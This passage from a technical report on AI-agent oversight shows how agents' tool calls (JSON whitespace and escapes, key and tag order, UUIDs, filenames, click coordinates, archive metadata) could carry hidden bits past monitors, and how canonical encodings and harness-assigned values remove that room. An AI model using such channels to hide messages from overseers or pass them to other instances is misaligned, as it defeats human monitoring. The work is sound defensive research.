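A strict schema may not fix the white space in a model's output. OpenAI's 2024 explanation lists a brace followed by a line break among the valid ways to begin an object, so its grammar left some white space free. Its current guide warns that in JSON mode, an older setting that guarantees valid JSON but no particular schema, a model may produce white space until it hits the token limit. Designers who run their own models have more control, because the open-source decoders XGrammar (`any_whitespace`) and llguidance (`whitespace_flexible`)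 have had settings for flexible white space. A reviewer should look up the default in the installed version, turn the flexibility off and inspect the raw output.

### MCP's wider schema language

The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 revision lets tools describe their arguments with any keyword from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema. Some of these keywords combine several schemas. A union, written with `anyOf` or `oneOf`, accepts a value that fits one of several descriptions. An author might use one to make a tool more convenient:

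```json
"priority": {
  "anyOf": [
    {"type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]},
    {"type": "string",
     "enum": ["lowest", "low", "normal", "high", "highest"]}
  ]
}
```

If a priority field accepts a number or a string and the tool treats 3 and "normal" as aliases, every priority has two forms, and the union adds 1 bit even under constrained decoding. Unions of whole objects can add more, because each branch can have its own fields and optional parts. For each action, a reviewer should add up the forms in every branch that leads to it.

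Combining schemas with `allOf` can also leave an object open to undeclared fields. `additionalProperties: false` recognizes only fields declared beside it, so developers often find that it rejects fields from the other parts, and they remove it. Setting `unevaluatedProperties: false` on the combined schema allows the fields declared in any part and rejects all others.

The wider language also lets an author write a conditional rule that allows a note only for urgent reports, which leaves less freedom than always allowing one. But OpenAI's strict mode doesn't support conditional rules or `allOf`, and Anthropic's doesn't support schemas that refer to themselves. A harness may have to simplify a server's schema before a provider will accept it, and any rules this removes have to be checked afterwards.

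### Effects on accuracy

Small models often make tool calls more accurately under a strict format. This matters because a format that made agents much worse at their work would not be worth using. *XGrammar-2* (2026) tested models with and without constrained decoding on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use. With constrained decoding, the share of correct calls from Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, rose from 33 to 78 percent, mainly because malformed calls disappeared.

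A call that fits the schema can still be wrong. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), restricting the function name to real functions stopped models from inventing functions. But without reasoning first, a model with 1.5 billion parameters still chose the wrong real function in 24.5 percent of cases, and one with 7 billion did so in 9.5 percent. After 32 tokens of reasoning, those errors fell to zero.

Enums of tool names had mixed results in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025). They raised one model's tool selection from 49.5 to 78.1 percent on one benchmark, but cut a smaller model's reliability score from 83.6 to 60.9 percent on another. The list probably made the smaller model more likely to call a tool when none was suitable, even though "None" was one of the options. A model may therefore not use an escape value such as "unfiled" even when the schema includes one. *The Constraint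 Tax* (2026) concludes that constraints help when they remove syntax errors and hurt when they turn visible format failures into valid but wrong decisions. The second case is worse for a supervisor than a crash, because the wrong action goes ahead.

Researchers disagree about whether requesting a format or enforcing it reduces accuracy more on reasoning tasks. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing, first comparing free answers with answers in a requested format, then enforcing the format with a grammar. In the six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost nothing when asked for a format. By contrast, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that on 200 school mathematics problems,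 asking for JSON did little harm or even helped, while enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

A third result is that enforcement does no harm. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared constrained and unconstrained answers from eleven open models, keeping the prompt and expected format the same. Constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding, and rules that excluded impossible answers, such as ones of the wrong type or length, raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percent. The paper also proves that if the reasoning is already fixed and the correct answer is permitted, constraints can't lower that answer's probability, because the decoder only divides it by numbers no greater than 1. In the folder example, the probability of "finance" rose from 0.6 to 0.86.

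The proof assumes that the schema allows the correct answer and that the model's reasoning is fixed before the grammar applies. These two conditions probably account for much of the disagreement. If the grammar applies while the model is still working out its answer, it can change the reasoning and may make it worse. *Inference for Reasoning Models* switched off the models' separate thinking phase, so they couldn't reason before the grammar applied.

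The experiments in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) fit this explanation. Fan asked four commercial models to solve hard mathematics problems inside a long JSON template. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent with or without the template, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 percent, largely because its answers hit the token limit. Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model with simpler schemas. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the token limit. When Fan forced it to answer through a function call, it skipped its reasoning and scored 10 percent, compared with 60 percent in free text.

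Letting the model reason first recovered about 80 percent of Haiku's loss and 87 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues got similar results by having a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. They caution against applying their figures to function calling, where meeting a constraint can be part of answering correctly, but *Brief Is Better* suggests that the order matters there too.

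An agent should therefore finish its reasoning before it begins the call, and the grammar should apply only to the call. Anthropic's structured outputs already leave the model's thinking unconstrained. OpenAI's 2024 announcement instead suggests putting a reasoning field inside the structured output. In a tool call, that field would be free text of any length, sent to the server and copied into the logs. The harness should also keep the agent's reasoning where other instances can't read it.

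## Giving each action exactly one accepted encoding

A server that checks finished calls against the strict schema still accepts at least 51,840 texts for the same `save_report` request, even with the filename fixed. It is simpler to accept only one text for each action, its canonical form, than to remove the remaining variations one by one.

### The uniqueness condition

Brömme (2026), in *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class*, a working draft about cryptographic systems, states exactly what such a format has to achieve. An encoder, enc, turns an object into bytes. A decoder, dec, turns the bytes it accepts back into an object. For every object x, the two must satisfy

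dec⁻¹({x}) = {enc(x)}.

The left side is the set of all byte strings that the decoder reads as x. The right side contains only the encoder's output for x. For a tool call, x is an action, such as saving a particular report in a particular folder. If the condition holds, each action has exactly one accepted encoding, so its syntactic slack is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

The decoder has to enforce the rule that each action has exactly one accepted encoding. A deterministic encoder, one that always produces the same output for the same input, can't guarantee this. In Brömme's example, an encoder always writes one half as "1/2". If the decoder also reads "2/4" as one half, that value has two accepted encodings. This matters for agents because the model writes its own text, so it can write "2/4" even if the official encoder always writes "1/2".

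Brömme's sample code does this in three steps. It decodes the incoming bytes, encodes the result again, and accepts the input only if the two byte strings match. "2/4" decodes to one half, one half encodes to "1/2", and the mismatch exposes the second spelling. (A later section discusses whether to refuse such a call or rewrite it.)

The condition depends on what counts as the same object. Two different byte strings encode the same object only if an application treats them alike. Brömme leaves open whether the approach carries over to language models and their tools, because these often don't clearly specify what counts as the same. Tool calls are an easier case outside free-text fields, since a reviewer can check which inputs the tool treats alike.

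A format breaks the condition if it has several codes for one object, because the sender can signal by choosing among them. It also does so if several objects share a code, because the receiving program can't tell them apart and may carry out the wrong action.

### A save_report call in canonical JSON

Designers who use JSON can start from *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, RFC 8785, 2020), which defines one standard text for any piece of JSON data. It is meant for digital signatures, which fail if a single byte of the signed text changes. The RFC is informational rather than an official internet standard, but several open-source libraries implement it.

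Suppose the model writes this call, which the strict schema accepts:

```json
{
  "format": "pdf",
  "folder": "fin\u0061nce",
  "tags": ["sales", "q3", "europe", "draft"],
  "priority": 3.0,
  "filename": "q3sales1",
  "note": null
}
```

JCS turns it into canonical form as follows:

1. **Duplicate keys.** JCS forbids them. If the call contained `priority` twice, many parsers would keep the last value and discard the first, which the sender could have set to anything. The parser itself has to report the duplicate, because the data structure it produces no longer shows one. (Two programs may also keep different values, a parser mismatch that a later section covers.)
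2. **White space.** JCS removes all of it between elements.
3. **Numbers.** JCS writes each number as JavaScript does, so `3.0` and `3e0` become `3`, `4.50` becomes `4.5`, and minus zero becomes `0`.
4. **Strings.** The escape `\u0061` becomes the letter "a". Only quotation marks, backslashes and control characters keep an escape, and each has a single permitted spelling.
5. **Keys.** JCS sorts them by the numerical codes of their characters, including the keys of nested objects. For lowercase English names this is alphabetical order.
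6. **Bytes.** JCS encodes the finished text in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the internet.

The result is a single line:

`{"filename":"q3sales1","folder":"finance","format":"pdf","note":null,"priority":3,"tags":["sales","q3","europe","draft"]}`

Requiring a canonical form cuts the countable slack from 57.0 to 45.9 bits, and white space and escapes no longer add any. Constrained decoding reached the same total, but an agent that writes its own client can bypass it. A server can check for the canonical form no matter which client sent the call. Rundgren and colleagues point out that the canonical form is valid JSON, so programs can also send it over the network.

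The main drawback is that the output is harder to read. In one example, an address record that began with the person's name comes out in the order address, city, name, state, zip. Everything is also on one line, which makes debugging harder.

### What the JSON rules leave open

JCS does not account for how the receiving tool interprets a call. If the tool treats two different JSON values as equivalent, the designer has to add a rule that accepts only one of them.

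Array order is the first gap in `save_report`. JCS never reorders an array, because the order may matter, as in a list of steps. The document store ignores the order of the tags, so the designer can require them in alphabetical order: draft, europe, q3, sales. This removes the 4.6 bits that tag order could carry and leaves only the filename's 41.4. If the store displayed the first tag as the report's main category, sorting would change the request, but the designer could put the main category in a separate field and sort the rest.

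JCS also produces different texts for a missing note, a null note and an empty one. Under the loose schema, where all three mean "no note", the choice among them would still carry 1.6 bits after canonicalization. The strict schema avoids this by accepting only null, provided its ban on empty strings is enforced. Accepting only null would be wrong for some tools, such as one that edits existing reports, where a missing note might mean "leave the note alone" and a null note might mean "delete it".

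*AEX* (Guan, 2026) is a scheme for signing requests to language models and the responses to them. In one of its modes, the signed data includes a list of selected fields that were absent from the request, so an intermediary can't add one of them without detection.

Default values create a similar choice. If `format` were optional and defaulted to PDF, the model could request a PDF by either omitting the field or writing "pdf", which would leave 1 bit of slack. The strict schema requires the field. This also keeps old records clear, because if the default later changed to DOCX, a record without the field would appear to request a different file.

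Guan's scheme can sign two hashes (short fingerprints computed from data): one of the request as the client sent it and one of the request with defaults filled in. This helps an auditor who needs to know what an intermediary changed. But the hash of the original request can reveal which form the sender chose, because a reader who knows the few possible forms and anything else that went into the hash can hash each form and look for a match. Logs that other agents can read should therefore contain hashes of the canonical form only.

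JCS also doesn't remove aliases. In Brömme's example, an application treats the currency symbols "USDC" and "usdc" as the same. They are different JSON strings, so the application has to supply a rule such as "lowercase only".

Numbers and times stored as strings can also be written in more than one way. Rundgren and colleagues show that a program can read "055" as a number and write it back as "55", or turn a time ending in `10Z` into one ending in `10.000Z`. Canonical JSON doesn't remove these differences because it leaves the contents of strings unchanged. A pattern in the schema can forbid leading zeros and fix the number of decimal places.

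In Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, the letter é can be one character or a plain e followed by a combining accent. The two look identical on screen, and JCS requires software to leave both forms unchanged, so a note with ten of these letters could carry 10 hidden bits. Unicode's normalization form NFC replaces the pair with the single character. The harness can apply NFC to the note before JCS, or the server can refuse notes that aren't in that form. NFC does not remove invisible characters or look-alike letters from other alphabets, which the next section covers.

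Brömme offers a short review procedure for finding these gaps. For each field, the reviewer asks which values the application treats as the same and whether their bytes are the same too. If not, the reviewer looks for a standard form that a program can compute, that the specification defines and that the software actually applies before it fixes the bytes. A standard form that exists only in theory doesn't count. Brömme rates fixed-size integers and true-or-false values as low risk, and rates text, numbers written as strings and arrays with no meaningful order as high risk. Applied to `save_report`, the procedure gives these rules:

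| Field | What the tool treats as the same | Rule to add to JCS |
|---|---|---|
| `folder`, `format` | Identical strings only | None |
| `priority` | Equal numbers | None |
| `tags` | The same tags in any order | Alphabetical order |
| `note` | Text that differs only in how Unicode composes its letters | NFC |
| `filename` | Depends on the document store | See the next section |

### Binary formats

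Some tools use binary formats instead of JSON. These have no white space or escapes, but they can still encode the same value in several ways. *Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)* (Bormann and Hoffman, 2020) defines a compact format with data types much like JSON's. CBOR deliberately allows alternative encodings so that small devices can use whichever is easiest. For instance, a device can start sending a list before it knows its length, then mark the end.

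*CBOR Serialization and Determinism* (Lundblade, 2026), a draft internet standard, lists six encodings of the number 3, ranging from one to nine bytes. The choice among them can convey about 2.6 bits. One of the six uses CBOR's notation for very large numbers, where decoders ignore leading zeros, so there is no fixed limit on the number of possible encodings.

A less obvious source of multiple encodings is NaN ("not a number"), the special value that floating-point arithmetic uses for invalid results. A NaN has up to 52 bits of payload with no formally defined use. Statistical software written in the language R uses these bits to distinguish kinds of missing data. JSON has no NaN, but a binary tool-call format that accepts NaN could carry a hidden message in the payload.

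Lundblade's deterministic rules remove all these choices. The encoder must use the shortest form of each number, give the length of every list and string at the start, sort the keys and write only one kind of NaN. But a decoder can conform to the draft and still accept unsorted keys, and many also accept the longer forms of numbers. This is the "2/4" problem again, because the official encoder produces only one encoding but the decoder accepts many. To satisfy the uniqueness condition, a server needs serialization checking, the draft's term for rejecting valid CBOR that breaks the deterministic rules.

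A specification also has to name the exact rules it uses, because "sorted" can mean different things. Deterministic CBOR compares keys in encoded form, which for short keys begins with their length. It would order the keys of `save_report` as note, tags, folder, format, filename, priority, while JCS puts filename first. The 2020 CBOR standard described deterministic encoding but left some decisions to applications. Bormann (2025) argues in *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)* that leaving these decisions open makes it harder for general-purpose software to offer deterministic encoding as an option.

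Even the strictest of these rules only fix how each data type is encoded, not which type or format represents a value. If a tool accepts a date in two formats, or the quantity 2 as either an integer or a floating-point number, each version has its own deterministic encoding. Lundblade solves this for dates by permitting only one format. Permitting a single type would also work for numbers, but Lundblade prefers giving each value its smallest representation, so that 2 is always an integer and 2.000001 is always a floating-point number.

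Protocol Buffers (Protobuf), a binary format from Google, is a poor basis for a canonical form. Protobuf's *Proto Serialization Is Not Canonical* warns that the output "is not (and cannot be) canonical". Even in deterministic mode, the same message can produce different bytes after a change to the schema, application, build settings or Protobuf library. The developers leave the order of fields undefined so that they can optimize it later, and they want some configurations to scramble it so that programmers don't depend on it.

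Unknown fields are a deeper obstacle to giving each Protobuf message exactly one encoding. A program with an older schema keeps fields it doesn't recognize and passes them on, which lets old and new software work together. But it can't put their contents into a standard order, because Protobuf marks a nested message and a byte string the same way. In an agent's tool calls, these fields are undeclared arguments that can pass through several programs without being removed.

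The blockchain project Cosmos faced the same weakness because its signatures require identical bytes in every programming language, so it drafted stricter rules in *Deterministic Protobuf Serialization* (2020). The Protobuf documentation recommends that developers who need a fingerprint of a message write a function that names every field. A harness can use the same method for tool calls by reading the declared fields, rejecting the call if there are any others, and building a new message from the values. The decode-and-compare check is unsuitable here because a library update could make it reject correct calls.

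Some binary formats are designed to allow only one valid encoding for each value. Brömme points to Binary Canonical Serialization, which came out of the Diem blockchain project. Its decoders reject any other encoding, including one with a length field that is longer than necessary.

### Several codes for one object

Even a carefully specified format can have a second accepted encoding that goes unnoticed. In ECDSA, a widely used digital signature scheme, a signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). If (r, s) is valid for a message, so is (r, n − s), where n is a large number fixed by the scheme. The verifier uses the inverse of s modulo n, and replacing s with n − s changes only the sign of that inverse. The verifier then computes the mirror image of the same point on a curve, and both signatures pass because it compares only the point's horizontal coordinate with r.

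Brömme works through the arithmetic with n = 23 and the signature (8, 18). The second signature is (8, 5), because 23 − 18 = 5. The inverse of 18 modulo 23 is 9, since 18 × 9 = 162, which is 1 more than a multiple of 23. The inverse of 5 is 14, which equals −9 modulo 23.

Anyone who sees one of the signatures can compute the other without the secret key. A program that only forwards an agent's signed requests could therefore hide 1 bit in each. The usual remedy is the low-S rule, under which the verifier accepts a signature only if s is at most n/2. In the example, it accepts 5 and refuses 18. The rule leaves one valid form of each signature, but doesn't make signatures harder to forge.

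Not all verifiers apply the rule. Ethereum refuses transactions with a high s, but `ecrecover`, the built-in function that programs on Ethereum use to check other signatures, still accepts both forms. Bitcoin's common signing library produces only low values, but the network's consensus rules don't require them. A reviewer therefore has to check what the verifier accepts as well as what the usual software produces.

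Even under the low-S rule, the same message has a vast number of valid ECDSA signatures, because the signer normally picks a new random number for each one. If an agent's actions need signatures, the harness should hold the key and sign them.

### One code for several objects

The opposite failure caused the 2022 theft from Nomad, a bridge that transferred assets between blockchains. Before releasing funds, its software checked whether it had confirmed a message. It looked up a value called a root for the message, then the time at which it had confirmed that root, and accepted any time other than zero as proof.

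Ethereum's storage returns zero, not an error, for an entry that nobody has written, so an unknown message had a root of zero. In June 2022, an upgrade set the confirmation time of root zero to 1. Zero then meant both "no record of this message" and "confirmed", so the bridge accepted made-up messages from anyone. Attackers began exploiting the flaw on 1 August, and the bridge lost more than $190 million.

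Brömme's correction gives the two meanings separate codes. The software stores an explicit "confirmed" marker for each root, which is false by default, and never accepts zero as a confirmed root. The failure went beyond encoding, since auditors had reported a closely related problem in June and rated it low risk.

A tool call can fail in the same way if canonicalization merges values that the tool distinguishes. For example, if the harness for the report-editing tool replaced every missing note with null to remove a seemingly redundant encoding, each request to leave a note unchanged would delete it.

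JCS can cause such a merger too, because it treats numbers as double-precision floating-point values, which can't represent every large integer. If a tool identified documents by number, the identifiers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would both be encoded as the first, and the call could open or delete the wrong document. Rundgren and colleagues require applications to use strings for numbers that don't fit this format, and recommend keeping true integers within 9,007,199,254,740,991 of zero.

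### When a merger changes the action

*Faramesh*, the access-control system that converts agents' actions into a standard representation, shows how hard it can be to decide which differences between requests matter. Its canonicalizer fills in defaults, puts fields in a fixed order, replaces synonyms with terms from a controlled vocabulary and discards the agent's explanations. Requests with the same effect are supposed to come out identical.

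One worked example has three requests to send an email with the body "ok". The second lists the fields in a different order, and the third adds a `meta` field and a space after "ok". All three get the same canonical form, without the extra field or the space. Merging the first two is safe if the email tool reads its fields by name, and dropping `meta` is safe if the tool ignores it. Removing the space, however, changes the text that the recipient gets.

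A space after "ok" could carry a hidden signal that few people would notice, and trimming it prevents this. But a general rule that trims trailing spaces would also alter messages in which they have a function. Many email programs recognize the start of a signature by a line with two hyphens and a space, and in Markdown, a common notation for formatted text, two spaces at the end of a line force a line break. If a designer wants this rule for a certain field, the tool's description should state that the field can't end in a space, so that agents and users know about the limit.

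The tool should run exactly the form that the check approved. If the system approves the canonical form of an email but sends the original, a space that the canonical form removed will still reach the recipient, and the record of the decision won't match the email that was sent.

*Faramesh* also uses the hash of the canonical form to recognize repeated requests and avoid executing them twice. In one test, a million duplicates sent by 64 parallel workers produced no double executions. If two meaningfully different emails had the same canonical form, the system would treat the second as a repeat and might never send it.

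The other worked example merges actions with different names. A sentence asking to deploy the payments service to production, a `deploy` call with the environment "prod" and a `release` call with the environment "production" all become the same action. That is right for many companies, but in others, deploying puts new code on the servers and releasing makes it available to customers, sometimes weeks later. An approval to deploy would then also cover a release. The list of synonyms therefore has to come from the people who run the tool, and each entry must be checked against what the tool does.

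*Faramesh* requires that all requests with the same effect collapse into one form. No general method can guarantee this because, as Brömme notes, whether two representations mean the same thing is undecidable in general, meaning no program can always give the right answer. But a designer can meet the requirement for a small set of tools with fixed fields and a written list of equivalents. A harness that accepts only structured calls also avoids the much harder task of interpreting arbitrary English sentences.

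Tests need to catch a canonicalizer that gives different actions the same form, as well as one that gives equivalent actions different forms. In *Faramesh*'s determinism test, 10,000 requests produced a single hash. That is the right result for requests with the same meaning, but a faulty canonicalizer that gave every action the same form would also pass. A second set of tests should use pairs of actions that differ in one meaningful detail, such as the folder or a number in the note, and require different canonical forms.

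Canonicalization is unlikely to cause a noticeable delay. In *Faramesh*, it took a median of 0.42 milliseconds, and 95 percent of operations finished within 1.70 milliseconds. The whole decision, including the policy check and the log entry, took a median of 2.24 milliseconds. These tests ran on a single Apple M1 computer with an artificial workload, so a busy production system may be slower. But a language model often takes seconds to write a call, so even ten times these delays would add little to the wait.

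## File names, identifiers, coordinates and free text

With its tags sorted, the canonical `save_report` call still has 41.4 bits of slack, all in the filename. This is semantic slack, so reformatting can't remove it. Random keys, points on a screen and sentences in a note have the same problem. For values like these, the designer has to take the choice away from the agent or make it smaller. The options, in order of preference, are:

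1. **The harness or server assigns the value.** The agent has no choice, so the field carries 0 bits.
2. **The agent picks from a short list.** The slack is limited to the listed values that would do.
3. **The harness rounds the value.** The agent can still choose among the rounded values.
4. **The agent sets the value freely.** The reviewer records the full number of bits.

Rounding suits values that the user needs only approximately. The egress filter in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* rounds the average brightness of each outgoing image to one of eight levels, so the brightness can still carry up to 3 hidden bits per image. A single level would remove those bits, but it would also give dark and bright charts the same average brightness.

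### File names

The simplest way to stop the agent from choosing filenames is to have the harness number the files. The harness removes `filename` from the schema, saves the next report as `report-0418.pdf` and returns that name in the result, so the agent can still refer to the file later. This also prevents the agent from overwriting an old report by reusing its name.

A file name that is only a number doesn't help someone find the sales report, so the harness can add the folder and tags already in the call, as in `finance-q3-sales-0418.pdf`. The longer name gives the model no extra room for hidden signals, because the audit already covers the folder and tags. If the user wants a particular name, the harness should take it directly from the user, for instance through a text box, so that the model can't alter it.

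Sequence numbers show how many reports the store has received, and an agent can raise that count by saving extra reports. The next section covers signals in the number of calls.

Some file stores name each file after a hash of its contents, so identical files get identical names and anyone can check that a file still matches its name. An agent can't choose the name of a file it can't change, such as a scanned invoice that it only passes on. But if the agent writes the file, it can change the name by changing the wording. If it can also run code, it can compute the names of several versions before deciding which to save, and the name it picks will still look as if nobody chose it.

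A hash-derived name reveals nothing new to a reader who can open the file, since the contents determine the name. But a reader who can only list the folder sees a value that the agent can influence by changing the contents. The harness could mix a secret key into the hash so that the agent can't predict the name, but the agent might still see the name after saving and try again with different contents. A sequence number avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the contents.

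Sorting by hash has the same weakness. An agent that sends N images can choose among N! orders, which can carry 21.8 bits for ten images. The egress filter removes this choice by sorting images by their SHA-256 hash, a widely used 256-bit fingerprint. But if the agent makes the images itself, it can still influence the order, because changing an image slightly can change its place. The filter's designer is therefore too optimistic about such images in putting the remaining capacity at zero unless someone can find a second file with the same hash as a given one. For those images, the harness should use an order that doesn't depend on their content, such as the order in which the user asked for them. Alphabetical order is safe for the tags in `save_report` because the agent can't change how the listed tags are spelled.

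### Paths, times and archives

A tool that accepts a whole path also has syntactic slack. On most systems `reports/q3.pdf`, `./reports/q3.pdf` and `reports//q3.pdf` all lead to the same file, and an agent can add steps into a folder and back out, such as `reports/../`, any number of times. A harness can try to reduce paths to one standard form, but whether two paths match may depend on symbolic links and on whether the file system is case-sensitive. It is easier to let the agent pick a folder from a list and have the harness build the path.

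Having the harness assign or round times works well. If a report had a "prepared at" field that recorded seconds, an agent that could enter any time that day would have 86,400 options, or 16.4 bits. Rounding to the hour leaves 24 options, or 4.6 bits. If the harness fills in the field from its own clock, the agent can influence it only by choosing when to make the call.

Archives such as ZIP and tar files are harder because they store details about every file they contain. If an agent packs ten files, their order can carry 21.8 bits. Each file's modification time, recorded to the second, can carry nearly 25 bits if any time in the past year is plausible, or 249 bits for all ten files. The usual Unix permissions are nine on-or-off settings per file, which adds 90 bits. The agent could therefore vary about 360 bits without changing the files' contents.

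Software developers have worked on this problem for another reason, which is to make builds reproducible. A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces exactly the same bytes, so independent people can rebuild a program and check that nobody tampered with it. Archive details often prevent this. GNU's *Making tar Archives More Reproducible* explains that two sets of files with the same contents can produce different archives because their dates differ or their folders list them in a different order.

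Reproducible Builds' *Archive metadata* gives settings that remove these differences. For tar, the settings sort the files by name, give them all the same modification time, set the owner and group to zero and fix the permissions. The sort has to use one fixed locale (a system's language settings), because different locales can order the same names differently. For ZIP, the `-X` option leaves out extra fields that can hold more timestamps. Git's tar exports are usually the same each time, but its built-in compression doesn't reliably produce the same bytes.

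Ideally, the agent sends the harness separate files, and the harness builds the archive itself. If the harness has to accept a finished archive, it can unpack it and build a new one with its own settings.

Debian, a large Linux distribution, shows that fixed output is practical at scale. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Since 9 May 2026, Debian's software has blocked new packages that testers can't reproduce from entering the collection that becomes the next release. It also blocks updates that make an existing package unreproducible. Gevers added in a follow-up message that maintainers can ask for exceptions. In June, a Reproducible Builds test overview listed 36,485 packages for the next release (95.4 percent) as reproducible on ordinary PC processors. Another 3.3 percent built but came out different.

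Results are much worse where nobody enforces the rule. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a study by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main collection of Python packages. Only 15.4 percent of one rebuilding tool's packages, and 19.1 percent of another's, matched the published files byte for byte. When the researchers converted both versions to a standard form before comparing them, 60.2 and 78.9 percent of the rebuilds with equivalent source code matched. A normalizer could therefore remove many of the original differences.

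Builds can also stop being reproducible as tools change. In another study in the same report, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had once confirmed as reproducible. They could still build 83 percent, and 94 percent of those came out identical. Missing dependencies caused most of the failed builds. A harness that checks archives by rebuilding them should therefore keep the exact version of the archive tool it uses, because a routine update could make it reject legitimate archives.

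### Random keys and handles

Many tools ask the caller for a random request key so that the server can recognize a retry and avoid doing the job twice. The key is usually a UUID, a 128-bit identifier. *RFC 9562* specifies that version 4, the random kind, has six fixed bits and 122 random ones. If the agent fills in this field, it controls those 122 bits, about twice as many as in all the countable choices of the original `save_report` call. The server can't tell whether the value is random or an encrypted message, because an encrypted message also looks random.

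Other UUID versions help only a little. Version 7 starts with a 48-bit timestamp, which a server can compare with its clock, but up to 74 bits remain free. Version 8 leaves 122 bits to the implementer, and the standard lists embedding extra information as one possible use. A schema that accepts any valid UUID accepts both versions.

The harness should generate the request key, reuse it for every retry of the same action, and leave the field out of the model's schema. Alexander (2026) notes in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that the official TypeScript and Python libraries already use a counter for the request id, a separate field that the client library writes.

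A handle is an identifier that a server returns so that later calls can refer to something it has stored. Handles became more important in July 2026, when the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, which had let a server keep track of earlier calls on the same connection. In the protocol's example, a shopping tool creates a basket and returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model repeats whenever it adds an item. Alexander points out that widely used servers from GitHub, Notion, Linear and Stripe already work this way.

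The server chooses the handle, so an agent with one basket has no freedom in this field. An agent that can open eight baskets and use any of them for the same purchase has 3 bits of freedom per call. The tool can prevent this by limiting how many baskets an agent may have open.

An agent can also write a handle that doesn't exist. The Model Context Protocol advises servers to return an error, so that the model can create a new handle and continue. The call fails, but any log of it still contains whatever the agent wrote in the field. The harness should check each handle against those the agent has received and reject unknown ones before their text reaches a shared log.

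Alternatively, the harness can show the model a short label such as "basket 1" and insert the real handle itself. This also helps because, as Alexander discusses, a model may miscopy a long identifier or lose it when software summarizes a long conversation.

Handles also make it easier for agents to share. In one of Alexander's examples, a coordinating agent gives several subagents the same basket to work on one order. Anything one subagent puts in the basket is then visible to the others. Alexander recommends that servers check on every call whether the caller may use the handle, since handles end up in chat logs and in other agents' prompts. A reviewer should record which instances can open each handle.

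### Clicks and coordinates

An agent that works from screenshots usually clicks by giving the coordinates of a pixel. A button 120 pixels wide and 40 high has 4,800 positions that all do the same thing, so one click can carry 12.2 bits of hidden information. If the agent names the button instead, there is only one way to click it.

Playwright, a browser-automation tool from Microsoft, works this way by default when an agent uses it through MCP. According to Playwright's *Snapshots*, the tool sends the agent a text outline of the page in which every element has a reference such as `e10`. To click a checkbox, the agent sends `browser_click` with the target `e10`. References stay valid only until the page changes, and using an outdated one causes an error.

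The `target` field also accepts selectors, expressions that identify an element by its name, text or place in the page. One button might match `#submit`, `text=Submit` and many longer expressions. Playwright recommends references because they are more reliable, but it doesn't require them. A harness can require references with a pattern that allows only the letter e followed by a number, with an optional prefix for a frame within the page.

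Even then, some slack may remain, because the MCP version gives references to all the elements in its outline, including headings and list items. Clicking a button might have the same effect as clicking the text inside it. Playwright's command-line tool for agents gives references only to interactive elements such as buttons and links, and a harness for the MCP version could do the same.

The browser tool in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also clicks by reference. In a forum post, *Pass full browser_snapshot result when using selector (or add browser_click_by_selector)*, a user asked for a second tool that clicks by selector. This tool would be convenient but would bring back the extra ways of writing the same click.

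References don't work when a drawing program or map appears to the browser as a single image. For such pages, developers can turn on Playwright's *Vision Mode*, which adds tools that take coordinates. The click tool also lets the agent set a delay, which should be fixed unless the task requires a different value.

When a tool has to use coordinates, the harness can often reduce the number of positions the model can choose. If the click falls on a known button, the harness can move it to the centre, which leaves one position. On a drawing, it can round the click to a grid. If the grid's squares are 40 pixels wide and line up with the edges of a 120 by 40 pixel area, that area has three possible positions (1.6 bits) instead of 4,800. But a coarse grid can move a click onto the wrong object, so the squares should be no wider than the gaps between the objects a user might want to select.

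Browser tools can give an agent choices beyond where to click. For example, Playwright's snapshot tool has an optional `filename` field for saving the page outline to a file, so an agent that seems only to be reading a page can also choose a file name. The designer can remove that field or have the harness fill it in.

### Commands, code and prose

Free text leaves the most room for hidden signals. One example tool in the Model Context Protocol specification, `execute_sql`, takes a database query as text. Queries that return the same rows can differ in capitalization, spacing, comments and the order of their conditions, so only length limits the number of equivalent queries.

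Typed arguments (separate fields that each take a fixed kind of value) are the best replacement when the designer knows what the agent will need. A tool that looks up sales figures could take a region and a quarter, each from a list, and write the query itself. Typed arguments can also replace shell commands. `ls -la`, `ls -al` and `ls -l -a` all list the same files with the same details, while a `list_files` tool needs only a folder and two true-or-false fields.

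*AgenticOS* applies this to a whole operating system. Its agents can't start programs or open network connections directly. Instead, they use operations such as `FetchJSON` and `SendMessage`, and the system checks the fields of each one against a strict schema. High-risk agents may also have to write in a restricted language that can only combine the operations declared for their task. Someone has to write every operation in advance, so an agent can't do a job that nobody foresaw. *AgenticOS* also warns that a set of operations can become so general that agents can combine them into something like ordinary system access. Typed operations don't remove free text by themselves, because `SendMessage` still needs a message.

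Templates work for routine messages. The harness stores a sentence such as "The report in [folder] is ready for [purpose]", and the agent fills the gaps from lists. If the request fixes the folder but any of four purposes would be acceptable, the agent's choice of purpose can carry 2 hidden bits. Unusual messages don't fit a template, so a person may have to write them.

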